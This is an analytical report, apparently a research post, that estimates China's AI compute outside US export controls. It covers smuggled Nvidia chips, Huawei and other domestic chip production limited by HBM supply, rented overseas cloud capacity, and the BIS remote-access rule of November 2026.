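There is good evidence that smugglers have brought Blackwells into China, but it doesn't establish their exact share of smuggled chips. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available model in mid-2025, and the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments from April of that year. In November 2026, The Business Times reported that a Chinese data center had a GB300 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products (*Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*).

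ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e counts each of CNAS's chips as a full H100, though some are A100s. Correcting this would lower the total to about 415,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's 90% interval, 193,500 to 1.345 million, is also too wide, because it was made by adding the lower ends of the 2024 and 2025 intervals together and doing the same with the upper ends. That would be right only if a very low or very high count in one year always came with a similarly extreme count in the other. When Epoch AI combined the CNAS and ChinaTalk chip counts, it got an interval of 191,000 to 1.01 million chips, while adding the ends would have given 140,000 to 1.16 million.

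None of these estimates covers 2026, so an estimate of the stock in late 2026 would have to include another year of smuggling, whose size is unknown.

### Evidence published since April 2026

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on prosecutors or journalists. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for the server trade between the two countries in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices and chip mix of the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. But smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would reduce the total to between 90,000 and 120,000 H100e.

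The gap is therefore consistent with a flow of roughly 90,000 to 180,000 H100e from one country, or a seventh to a quarter of Epoch AI's median for all routes. It isn't proof that the servers held banned chips, and two countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons. For example, Malaysia might record a shipment as an export to Hong Kong while China records it as an import from Malaysia.

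The gap is also evidence about the detection rate. Megaspeed's data centers are in Malaysia, and Epoch AI values Megaspeed's missing chips at about $1.7 billion. If all of them went from there to China, this one known case could explain half of the gap, which would suggest that far more than 24.5% of the smuggling on that route has been detected. If Nvidia did find the chips in warehouses, the gap would have to come from other shipments, many of which may still be undetected.

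C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found much smaller numbers in individual records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 450 chips, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's count. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS considers it almost certain that its figures understate the flow, since it counted only chips that the documents named. The records show that the trade exists but are too incomplete to estimate its size.

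A restricted chip in a Chinese contract may not have been smuggled. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists four A100s that a state research institute bought. They could have come from the A100s that Chinese firms bought legally before October 2022.

Financing records for companies linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, list up to 764 servers and computing modules in China, worth $270 million, according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). One entry describes 1,024 chips with a combined speed of 989,000 trillion operations a second, or about 966 trillion each. That is close to the 16-bit speed of both the H100 and the H800, but the H800 was legal to export to China until October 2023. The records do not show which chip the servers contained or when they entered the country.

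The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) carries a New York Times investigation that traced nearly 400 servers with restricted chips to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. At eight chips per server, that would be about 3,200 chips.

In November 2026, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* made a much larger allegation, that Alice Huang's connections had helped Chinese companies obtain at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* puts the total at about 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) describes some of this as computing power rented in data centers and gives no figure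 for the chips physically in China. Grunewald says it is unclear how many of the 240,000 are among Megaspeed's known purchases.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 530,000 diverted H100e already includes about 400,000 that nobody had detected. If all these chips were in China and missing from Epoch AI's list, they could account for 240,000 of the undetected H100e. That would raise the detected amount from 130,000 to 370,000 and the detection rate from 24.5% to 70%, with no change in the total. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the new chips by 3.3 and add nearly 800,000 H100e to the total. But in practice, such a large discovery would also be a reason to suspect that the undetected flow was bigger than Epoch AI had assumed. ChinaTalk made this kind of adjustment after the Supermicro charges, when it raised the lower bound in its model and its median for 2025 went from 240,000 to 312,000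 H100e.

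## Chips made by Huawei and other Chinese firms

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had made AI chips totaling about 904,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 560,000 to 1.1 million. That is nearly twice ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases, and Huawei made more than three-quarters of the total. But most of Huawei's chips contained foreign parts that US rules now bar it from buying. To judge how much China can make without these parts, an estimator has to count them as well as the chips.

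### From parts to finished chips

A chip factory prints many copies of the same circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across, and cuts the wafer into dies. Tiny defects stop some dies from working, and the share that work is called the yield. A packaging company then mounts one or more processor dies beside stacks of HBM, which come from a memory factory, and some chips fail at this stage too.

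Huawei designs the Ascend chips, but other companies have made the parts. The processor dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's, and from SMIC, the largest contract chipmaker in China. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came mostly from Samsung in South Korea. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to produce a replacement for Samsung's HBM.

Every finished chip needs a full set of parts, so the scarcest part limits output:

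finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (working HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC and that China imported about 13 million HBM stacks. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, has two dies and eight stacks. The TSMC dies were therefore enough for 1.45 million chips and the memory for 1.63 million, so dies would limit output if Huawei had only these two stockpiles. If SMIC added a million working dies, there would be enough dies for 1.95 million chips, but memory would limit output to 1.63 million, and another million dies would not raise it. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, 1.3 million would be left.

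### Dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung

US rules already barred TSMC from making these dies for Huawei. According to Epoch AI, Huawei evaded the rules in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of wafers through a shell company. That amount is fairly consistent with the count of 2.9 million working dies. If wafers cost around $10,000 each, $500 million would have bought 50,000 of them. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size (roughly 665 square millimetres), which makes about 4 million dies in total and implies a yield of a little over 70%.

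The TSMC dies could have supplied nearly every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. If all the rest were the older, single-die 910B, the two years' chips contain just under 2 million dies. If a fifth of dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million, which is still less than the stockpile. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so some TSMC dies were probably left for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by about the middle of that year.

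China bought this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) legally. BIS announced its first controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, out of the 11.4 million it supplied directly. Those 7 million stacks would be enough for 875,000 910Cs before packaging losses, so four weeks of shipments may have provided memory for more chips than Huawei actually made in a full year. Buyers also had plenty of warning, since the American press had been reporting for months that the controls were coming.

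These chips are in China and they work, so they count as ungoverned compute regardless of where their parts came from. But extending the 2024 and 2025 trend into later years would assume that Huawei can repeat two very large purchases that the rules no longer allow.

### Why memory became the limit

Before 2025, the obvious obstacle for Huawei was manufacturing at SMIC. US controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so it has to make its best dies with older machines in more steps. Large dies are affected most because each one is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre smartphone dies working would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working.

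At that density, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, or 14 per wafer. In 2026 Huawei switched to the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for around 140 of these dies, and about 35% would work, or 50 per wafer. The 950 is slower than the 910C when measured in H100e, but in this example a wafer of 950 dies still provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910C dies. The real yields are not public, and the two chips use different versions of SMIC's process.

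SMIC could probably make enough dies even at these poor yields. In what they call a conservative forecast, Patel and colleagues put its capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. A third of the 2026 capacity, 20,000 wafers a month, would produce enough working dies for 1.7 million 910Cs a year, or about 6 million 950s. Patel and colleagues' figure of millions of dies a month from 20,000 wafers is too high, because that many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even with no defects.

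Gaps in the controls helped SMIC expand. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, often matched new American rules months late or not at all, and Chinese firms used these delays to stockpile machines. Huawei is also building its own factories and spent $7.3 billion on equipment for them in 2024.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. Making it requires stacking thin memory dies and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. CXMT could make about 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month in September 2025, but it had not yet installed the equipment to turn much of that into HBM. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

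The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was already reducing Huawei's output in 2025. By one estimate, Huawei had enough dies that year for almost 1.2 million chips, about 46% more than the 805,000 it was on course to finish. China's requests in trade talks also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. The government asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on buying from TSMC.

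Packaging is the least likely of the three steps to limit Huawei's chip production. Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to China for decades, and firms such as JCET and Tongfu have a lot of experience. Epoch AI assumes memory remains the limit, and notes that its estimates of what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM would be upper bounds if packaging or processor dies ran short first.

### Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026

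In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026, or about 880,000 H100e. It derived the 2026 figure from the kinds of memory Huawei could get. The table's last column is each count multiplied by the chip's rating, which is about 0.79 H100e for the 910C and 0.51 for both versions of the 950.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory | H100e |
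|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM: the 2024 stockpile, stretched by memory smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM provide about 43% of this computing power, and chips with Chinese HBM provide only 14%. The rest comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed to work without HBM. Its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's. Epoch AI infers that the memory is not HBM from that speed and from a purported photograph in which it seems to sit too far from the processor dies. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for processing users' prompts, which, like training, depends less on memory bandwidth.

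The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, but computing power rises by only about 55%. In 2025 most of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, and the newer 950 has a lower H100e rating because its dies are smaller. Memory bandwidth is a better measure for 2026. By that measure, the 1.5 million chips would equal about 1.15 million H100s.

The 910C figure is sensitive to small errors because it is calculated from what remains of a large stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used some of them in roughly 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but making them would have used 7.6 million if a fifth were lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same loss rate. If Huawei's share was 70%, the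 remainder would be enough for only 150,000 more, and if it was 90%, for 410,000.

The figure for the other 150,000 910Cs is based on Epoch AI's estimate of HBM smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei put smuggled memory into that year's chips and so saved part of the stockpile for 2026. To estimate the amount, it treated any unusual rise in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, which allegedly sold restricted HBM to China, as smuggling and converted the money into memory at $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. Some of the revenue may have risen for legitimate reasons, and smugglers could also be using suppliers that publish no accounts. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this trade had stopped, though they thought other sources might remain.

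The price has risen a great deal since then. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said that a stack of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, had gone from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At $15 a gigabyte, a 24-gigabyte stack would cost $360, which fits the older price. If the distributors' prices also rose about tenfold, the same revenue in 2026 would correspond to only about a tenth as much memory. That would remove most of the 80,000 950DTs in the last row of the table, but only about 4% of Huawei's computing power for the year.

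### Higher and lower estimates

American officials said in mid-2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, a quarter of later estimates. Patel and colleagues considered this far too low because SMIC could exceed it using only a small part of its capacity, and Huawei also had dies from TSMC. An estimate of only the chips made with SMIC's dies could be much closer to 200,000, but it would undercount China's total supply by leaving out chips made with TSMC's dies.

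There is a similar gap between forecasts for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million chips without more foreign HBM, and possibly as few as 250,000, while Epoch AI expects 1.5 million. They nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support, with Patel and colleagues forecasting 250,000 to 300,000 and Epoch AI 240,000. The forecasts differ in the other rows of the table. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out around the end of 2025. They also thought slower memory unsuitable for the leading language models, so they didn't allow for a chip like the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's count.

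Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. This match is weaker support than it seems, because the 750,000 950PRs in the total also come from a press report about Huawei's plans. Half of the estimate and the figure that seems to confirm it may both come from the company's own targets.

By late November Huawei still appeared to be aiming for the same number of 950PRs. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a short item on a Chinese investor site, cites brokers who give a target of about 750,000 for the year and say the chip is in mass production. The brokers don't expect large numbers of 950DTs until the end of 2026 or early 2027, which they attribute to limited production capacity rather than weak demand. If all 320,000 950DTs slipped into 2027, Huawei's output for 2026 would fall to about 1.2 million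 chips, or 720,000 H100e. Brokers' notes often favour the companies they cover, so the delay is perhaps the most credible of these claims.

### Is China making HBM in volume?

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the most disputed part of the estimate. In November 2026 Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, wrote that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Reports about CXMT, the company most likely to be first, changed almost monthly in the second half of the year:

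| Date in 2026 | Report on CXMT's HBM3E |
|---|---|
| August | Production in small quantities |
| 1 September | Trial production, with T-Head and Cambricon testing the memory for possible use in 2027 |
| 28 October | Regular production to start within two months, with 20% to 30% of chips usable |
| 7 December | Mass production under way, with a yield of 40% |

The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first report, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* added the details about customers. T-Head is Alibaba's chip company. The October figures come from Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the matter, and from Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026), which puts the yield at SK Hynix, the other big South Korean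 memory maker, at about 70%. The December report is 장's *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (2026), which cites an analysis. CXMT may have raised its yield from 20–30% to 40% in six weeks, or the two sources may have measured different things.

Low yields alone would not contradict Epoch AI's figure, which already seems to allow for them. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would use 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI treats 30,000 as the rate reached in December 2026 and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. The chips finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was using far fewer than 30,000 a month. This gives about 90,000 wafers, a quarter of the 360,000 that would result from assuming 30,000 a month for the whole year.

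Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of that output plus all of XMC's, which it estimates at a tenth of CXMT's, for a total of about 76,000 wafers. The version of the 950DT in its model has four stacks of eight memory dies, so 240,000 chips contain 7.7 million dies, or about 100 from each wafer. A wafer probably has room for around 500. If so, only one die in five ends up in a working Ascend chip, which is about what the October reports would suggest.

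The timing is harder to reconcile. If CXMT started regular HBM3E production in November or December 2026, the first Ascend chips to use that output would be finished in spring 2027. Memory from earlier trial runs could be in some 2026 chips, but probably not in 240,000 of them. CXMT or XMC might instead have supplied HBM3, the previous generation, which Epoch AI considers fast enough for the 950DT.

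Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as volume. The 240,000 chips need just under a million stacks of HBM. That is about 2% of the 47 million stacks Nvidia will use in 2026, if it sells the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects and each has eight stacks. A journalist could reasonably say that a country making that amount of HBM does not make it in volume.

The dispute over Chinese HBM has a modest effect on the estimated size of the pool in 2026. Without any Chinese HBM, Huawei's output that year would be about 760,000 H100e instead of 880,000. The dispute matters much more for later years, when the stockpile of foreign HBM is gone.

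### Huawei's own memory and the Ascend 960

Huawei has begun to describe the HBM in its newest chips as its own. It plans to present an HBM design in February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading chip conference, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). すまほん!! found the paper in a draft programme dated 23 November. 中财网 reports that the design has a 4,096-bit connection to the processor, twice as wide as in the HBM4 standard. A wider connection can carry more data at once, so it could make up for slower memory dies.

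Huawei's HBM design adds to supply only if someone makes the dies, and Downing notes that Huawei is shipping its HBM without naming the source. If the dies come from CXMT or XMC, the 240,000 950DTs already include them. If they come from abroad, they are part of the stockpile or the smuggled memory. Adding "Huawei HBM" as a separate source would therefore count the same dies twice.

The next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027. 中财网 reports that it will have 288 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second and an 8-bit speed of 2,000 trillion operations a second. That is twice the speed of the 950 and would make it the first Ascend chip to reach one H100e.

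Reports conflict on where the memory for Huawei's 960DT will come from. 中财网 presents the chip as a product of Huawei's breakthrough in HBM. According to Stan, Huawei has told customers that the chip will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some customers to find that memory themselves. Both South Korean companies say they follow the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. The Information's reporters spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and others who know its supply chain, which is better evidence than 中财网's summary of brokers' notes. They found no figures for how much memory is getting past export controls.

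Smuggled memory would make the 960DT very expensive. At $4,000 a stack, the chip's 288 gigabytes would cost $32,000 in 36-gigabyte stacks or $48,000 in 24-gigabyte ones. Epoch AI assumes that a whole 950DT sells for about $20,000. Ordinary cloud companies might refuse to pay for a 960DT with smuggled memory, but a government that wanted the chips for its own project might accept the price.

If customers supply the memory, estimators should count only processors that have been fitted with it as owned stock. Huawei could ship processors that wait months for memory or never get any, so a count of its shipments could include chips that nobody can use.

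### Other chipmakers and the cumulative total

About ten other Chinese companies sell AI chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they had sold nearly 1.2 million by the end of 2025, compared with Huawei's 1.25 million. But their chips are much slower, so they account for only 23% of the computing power.

| Maker | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
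| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | 0.15 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |

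T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, is the largest Chinese AI chipmaker after Huawei. By ChinaTalk's figures, its average chip has the same rating as Nvidia's H20. According to Patel and colleagues, Alibaba and Baidu can use their own chips in their big cloud businesses, while Cambricon sells to other companies and is popular with ByteDance.

The total is probably a little low for the end of 2025. The counts for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop around June of that year, and ChinaTalk leaves out some very small makers, such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, because it could find no specifications for their chips. Even if all five companies sold as much again as the table lists for the first three, the total would rise by less than 30,000 H100e. The companies that plan to go public may provide better figures, since they have to publish prospectuses.

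The ratings of Huawei's chips are a much bigger source of error. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI rates it against the H100 at 16 bits, which is fair for 16-bit work. For a model that runs in the 8-bit format, however, the 910C would not speed up as the H100 does. It would then be equivalent to about 0.4 H100s instead of 0.79.

If the same applied to the 910B, Huawei's chips through 2025 would be worth about 350,000 H100e for such work rather than 701,000. The total for all Chinese makers would drop to about 554,000, almost exactly the bottom of ChinaTalk's interval. ChinaTalk names the conversion of Huawei's chips as the main reason for its wide range, and this would explain why the interval extends much further below the central figure than above it.

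The number of Ascend chips looks more certain, since ChinaTalk's 1.25 million is within 5% of the 1.31 million that Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give for 2024 and 2025. The two estimates may not be independent, because ChinaTalk took its count from Epoch AI, which relies on SemiAnalysis for many of its other figures on Chinese production.

Adding Huawei's expected 880,000 H100e for 2026 brings the domestic total to about 1.8 million. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, which would put the other makers' output at 220,000 H100e for the year and the total at 2 million. If the 950DTs are delayed until 2027, the total would be closer to 1.8 million, even with the other makers included. Some chips made in the last months of 2026 will also still be in transit to data centers at the end of the year.

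## Computing power rented from data centers abroad

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can still rent them in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users had access to about 1.03 million H100e this way in early 2026 (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). This is more than its estimate for any other channel, including the 904,000 H100e from Chinese chipmakers, but it is also the figure ChinaTalk trusts least. A US rule has covered much of this trade since 19 November 2026, so anyone making an estimate also has to decide whether rented compute still counts as ungoverned.

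### How renting works

Suppose a data center operator buys Nvidia chips and installs them in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A developer in Shenzhen rents some of them, logs in over the internet, uploads its data and starts a training run. The chips stay in Malaysia, and only the output, such as a chatbot's answers or the parameters of a finished model, goes back to China.

Renting computing power from data centers abroad was generally lawful until November 2026. US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", the investor Stephen Wu says in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The law firm Wiley traces this position to 2009 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS concluded that year that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export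 regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, long before it controlled AI chips. Once the chip controls were in place, Google and Microsoft offered Chinese companies the use of Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, according to Osawa and Holmes's *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*.

The Biden administration tried to close the gap with its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which, according to TechSpot, would have made it a violation to lease restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers. The Trump administration said that May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to cloud services, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill had not become law by the end of July, when the law firm Freshfields discussed its prospects in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*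 (2026).

Some Chinese developers rent through intermediaries, which makes them harder to count. The New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A list of that data center's direct customers might not have included Alibaba.

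### Known clusters

Only a few deals have a published chip count. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arranged to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. A local company, Aolani Cloud, would own and run them in 500 racks of 72 chips (Tom's Hardware, *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). INF Tech, a much smaller Chinese firm, rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

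The largest known project is a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, but its size is much less certain. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. One rough forecast was that their largest joint cluster in Southeast Asia, presumably the one in Johor, would reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s (the later, faster Blackwell chip) in the summer of 2026.

| Chinese user | Provider or location | Chips | H100e |
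|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle, Johor | equivalent of 250,000 B300s (forecast) | 625,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 34,500 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | about 5,300 |

In the last column, a B200 counts as 2.3 H100e, or 2.5 in the rack systems that Aolani uses, and a B300 counts as 2.5. The three deals with a definite chip count total about 130,000 H100e, an eighth of ChinaTalk's median. Most of the estimate must therefore come from the Johor cluster and from projects whose size has to be judged.

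Press reports often give a rental contract's value but not the number of chips, which is hard to infer from the value alone. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal works out at $80,000 per chip, or about $1.83 an hour if it runs for five years. An estimator who knew only the contract's value and the late November 2026 market price for a B300, $7.19 an hour, would infer 19,000 chips for a one-year term or 3,800 for a five-year term. Carnegie says that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years, so the longer terms are probably more realistic.

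### Estimating what nobody has reported

ChinaTalk's simulation starts from reported projects and scales them up. In outline:

rented H100e = (clusters built for Chinese companies + capacity rented in other data centers) × multiplier for undiscovered access

The clusters built for Chinese companies include the Johor project, which ChinaTalk calls the biggest variable, and those of Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk gives a range of possible sizes for each cluster, and the range for INF Tech is narrow because its chip count is confirmed. The ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers come from tender documents and press reports. ChinaTalk has the least information about neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. It heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for access, but did not learn how many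 of these companies agreed.

Errors in the sizes of individual projects partly cancel out, as they do for individual sellers in the smuggling estimate, but an error in the multiplier does not.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026), published a month after ChinaTalk's estimate, sets a lower and an upper bound rather than using simulation to find a central value. The lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, is the sum of the rentals that journalists and researchers have reported. The upper bound, about 9 million H100e, is an estimate of all the compute that anyone could rent. King thinks the actual number is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate.

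The two estimates are closer than they look. If reported rentals total 670,000 H100e, ChinaTalk's median implies that about 65% of rented compute has been reported. Epoch AI assumed only 24.5% for smuggled compute, but smugglers have more reason to hide their deals than Tencent and ByteDance, whose rentals were lawful. Applying the smuggling rate to rentals would give 2.7 million H100e, well above the top of ChinaTalk's range.

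Their agreement is not strong confirmation, though, because both rely heavily on the same press coverage. The figure of 670,000 is also not a true minimum if some of the reported clusters were still under construction in May. The forecast for Johor alone is nearly as large as King's lower bound, so a delay of a few months there could have left the running compute far below that bound.

### What the 9 million figure measures

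King's upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that cloud companies have set aside for the leading American AI developers leaves 11 million. Sorting through a mixed category of Nvidia's other customers reduces the figure to about 9 million.

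The result is the amount of compute that no rule stopped Chinese companies from renting. It gives almost no information about how much they used, because banks, start-ups, drug companies and other customers rent from the same capacity. The cloud companies also need many of the chips themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the large cloud companies rent out only part of what they own, and Google's custom chips alone amount to almost 4 million H100e.

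Cost is another reason to doubt a total close to 9 million H100e. Tencent agreed to pay about $35,000 per H100e for its whole contract. At that price, renting 9 million would cost more than $300 billion. The reported rentals of 670,000 H100e would cost $23 billion, which several of China's biggest technology companies could plausibly commit over a number of years.

The location of the world's AI compute puts a tighter limit on renting in third countries, the route that worries Washington most. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for everywhere else. Of King's 20 million H100e, that share is about 3.6 million for Europe, Japan, the Gulf states, Southeast Asia and all other regions combined. Chinese users could not have rented more than this in third countries at the end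 of 2025, and the real limit is lower because those countries have their own customers. If none of the rented chips were in the United States, ChinaTalk's median would be more than a quarter of the 3.6 million.

Rentals from data centers in the United States could raise the total. The Carnegie Endowment considers them probable but has much less evidence for them than for rentals in Southeast Asia. Such access can go unnoticed. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, Shenzhen University's use of A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud service came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

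### The rule of November 2026

In 2026, BIS's enforcement arm began listing the countries in which Chinese firms used Nvidia chips remotely, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, although it had no power at the time to stop the rentals. The new rule followed in November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

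The rule still controls chips, not the rental service itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. The requirement also applies if an operator bought the chips for other customers and later gives Chinese customers access above that threshold.

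"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in combined total processing performance (TPP). Dividing by the H100's rating gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) provides a check on this division by equating a TPP of 790,000,000 with roughly 50,000 H100s, which would make the limit of 12,000,000 about 760 H100s. The limit is equivalent to 333 B200s, fewer than five of the 500 racks in Aolani's cluster. Even INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven times the limit. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, judges the limit low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

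A developer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large project among several sites, because it also applies to data centers that share work over a network. Using unconnected sites would be lawful but of little use for training. At full speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. Unconnected sites could still run copies of a finished model, and a company with many small contracts could serve a fair number of users.

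Operators that already provided more than this to Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future exports. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it would matter less to an operator that already has all the chips it needs and serves only Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may challenge them.

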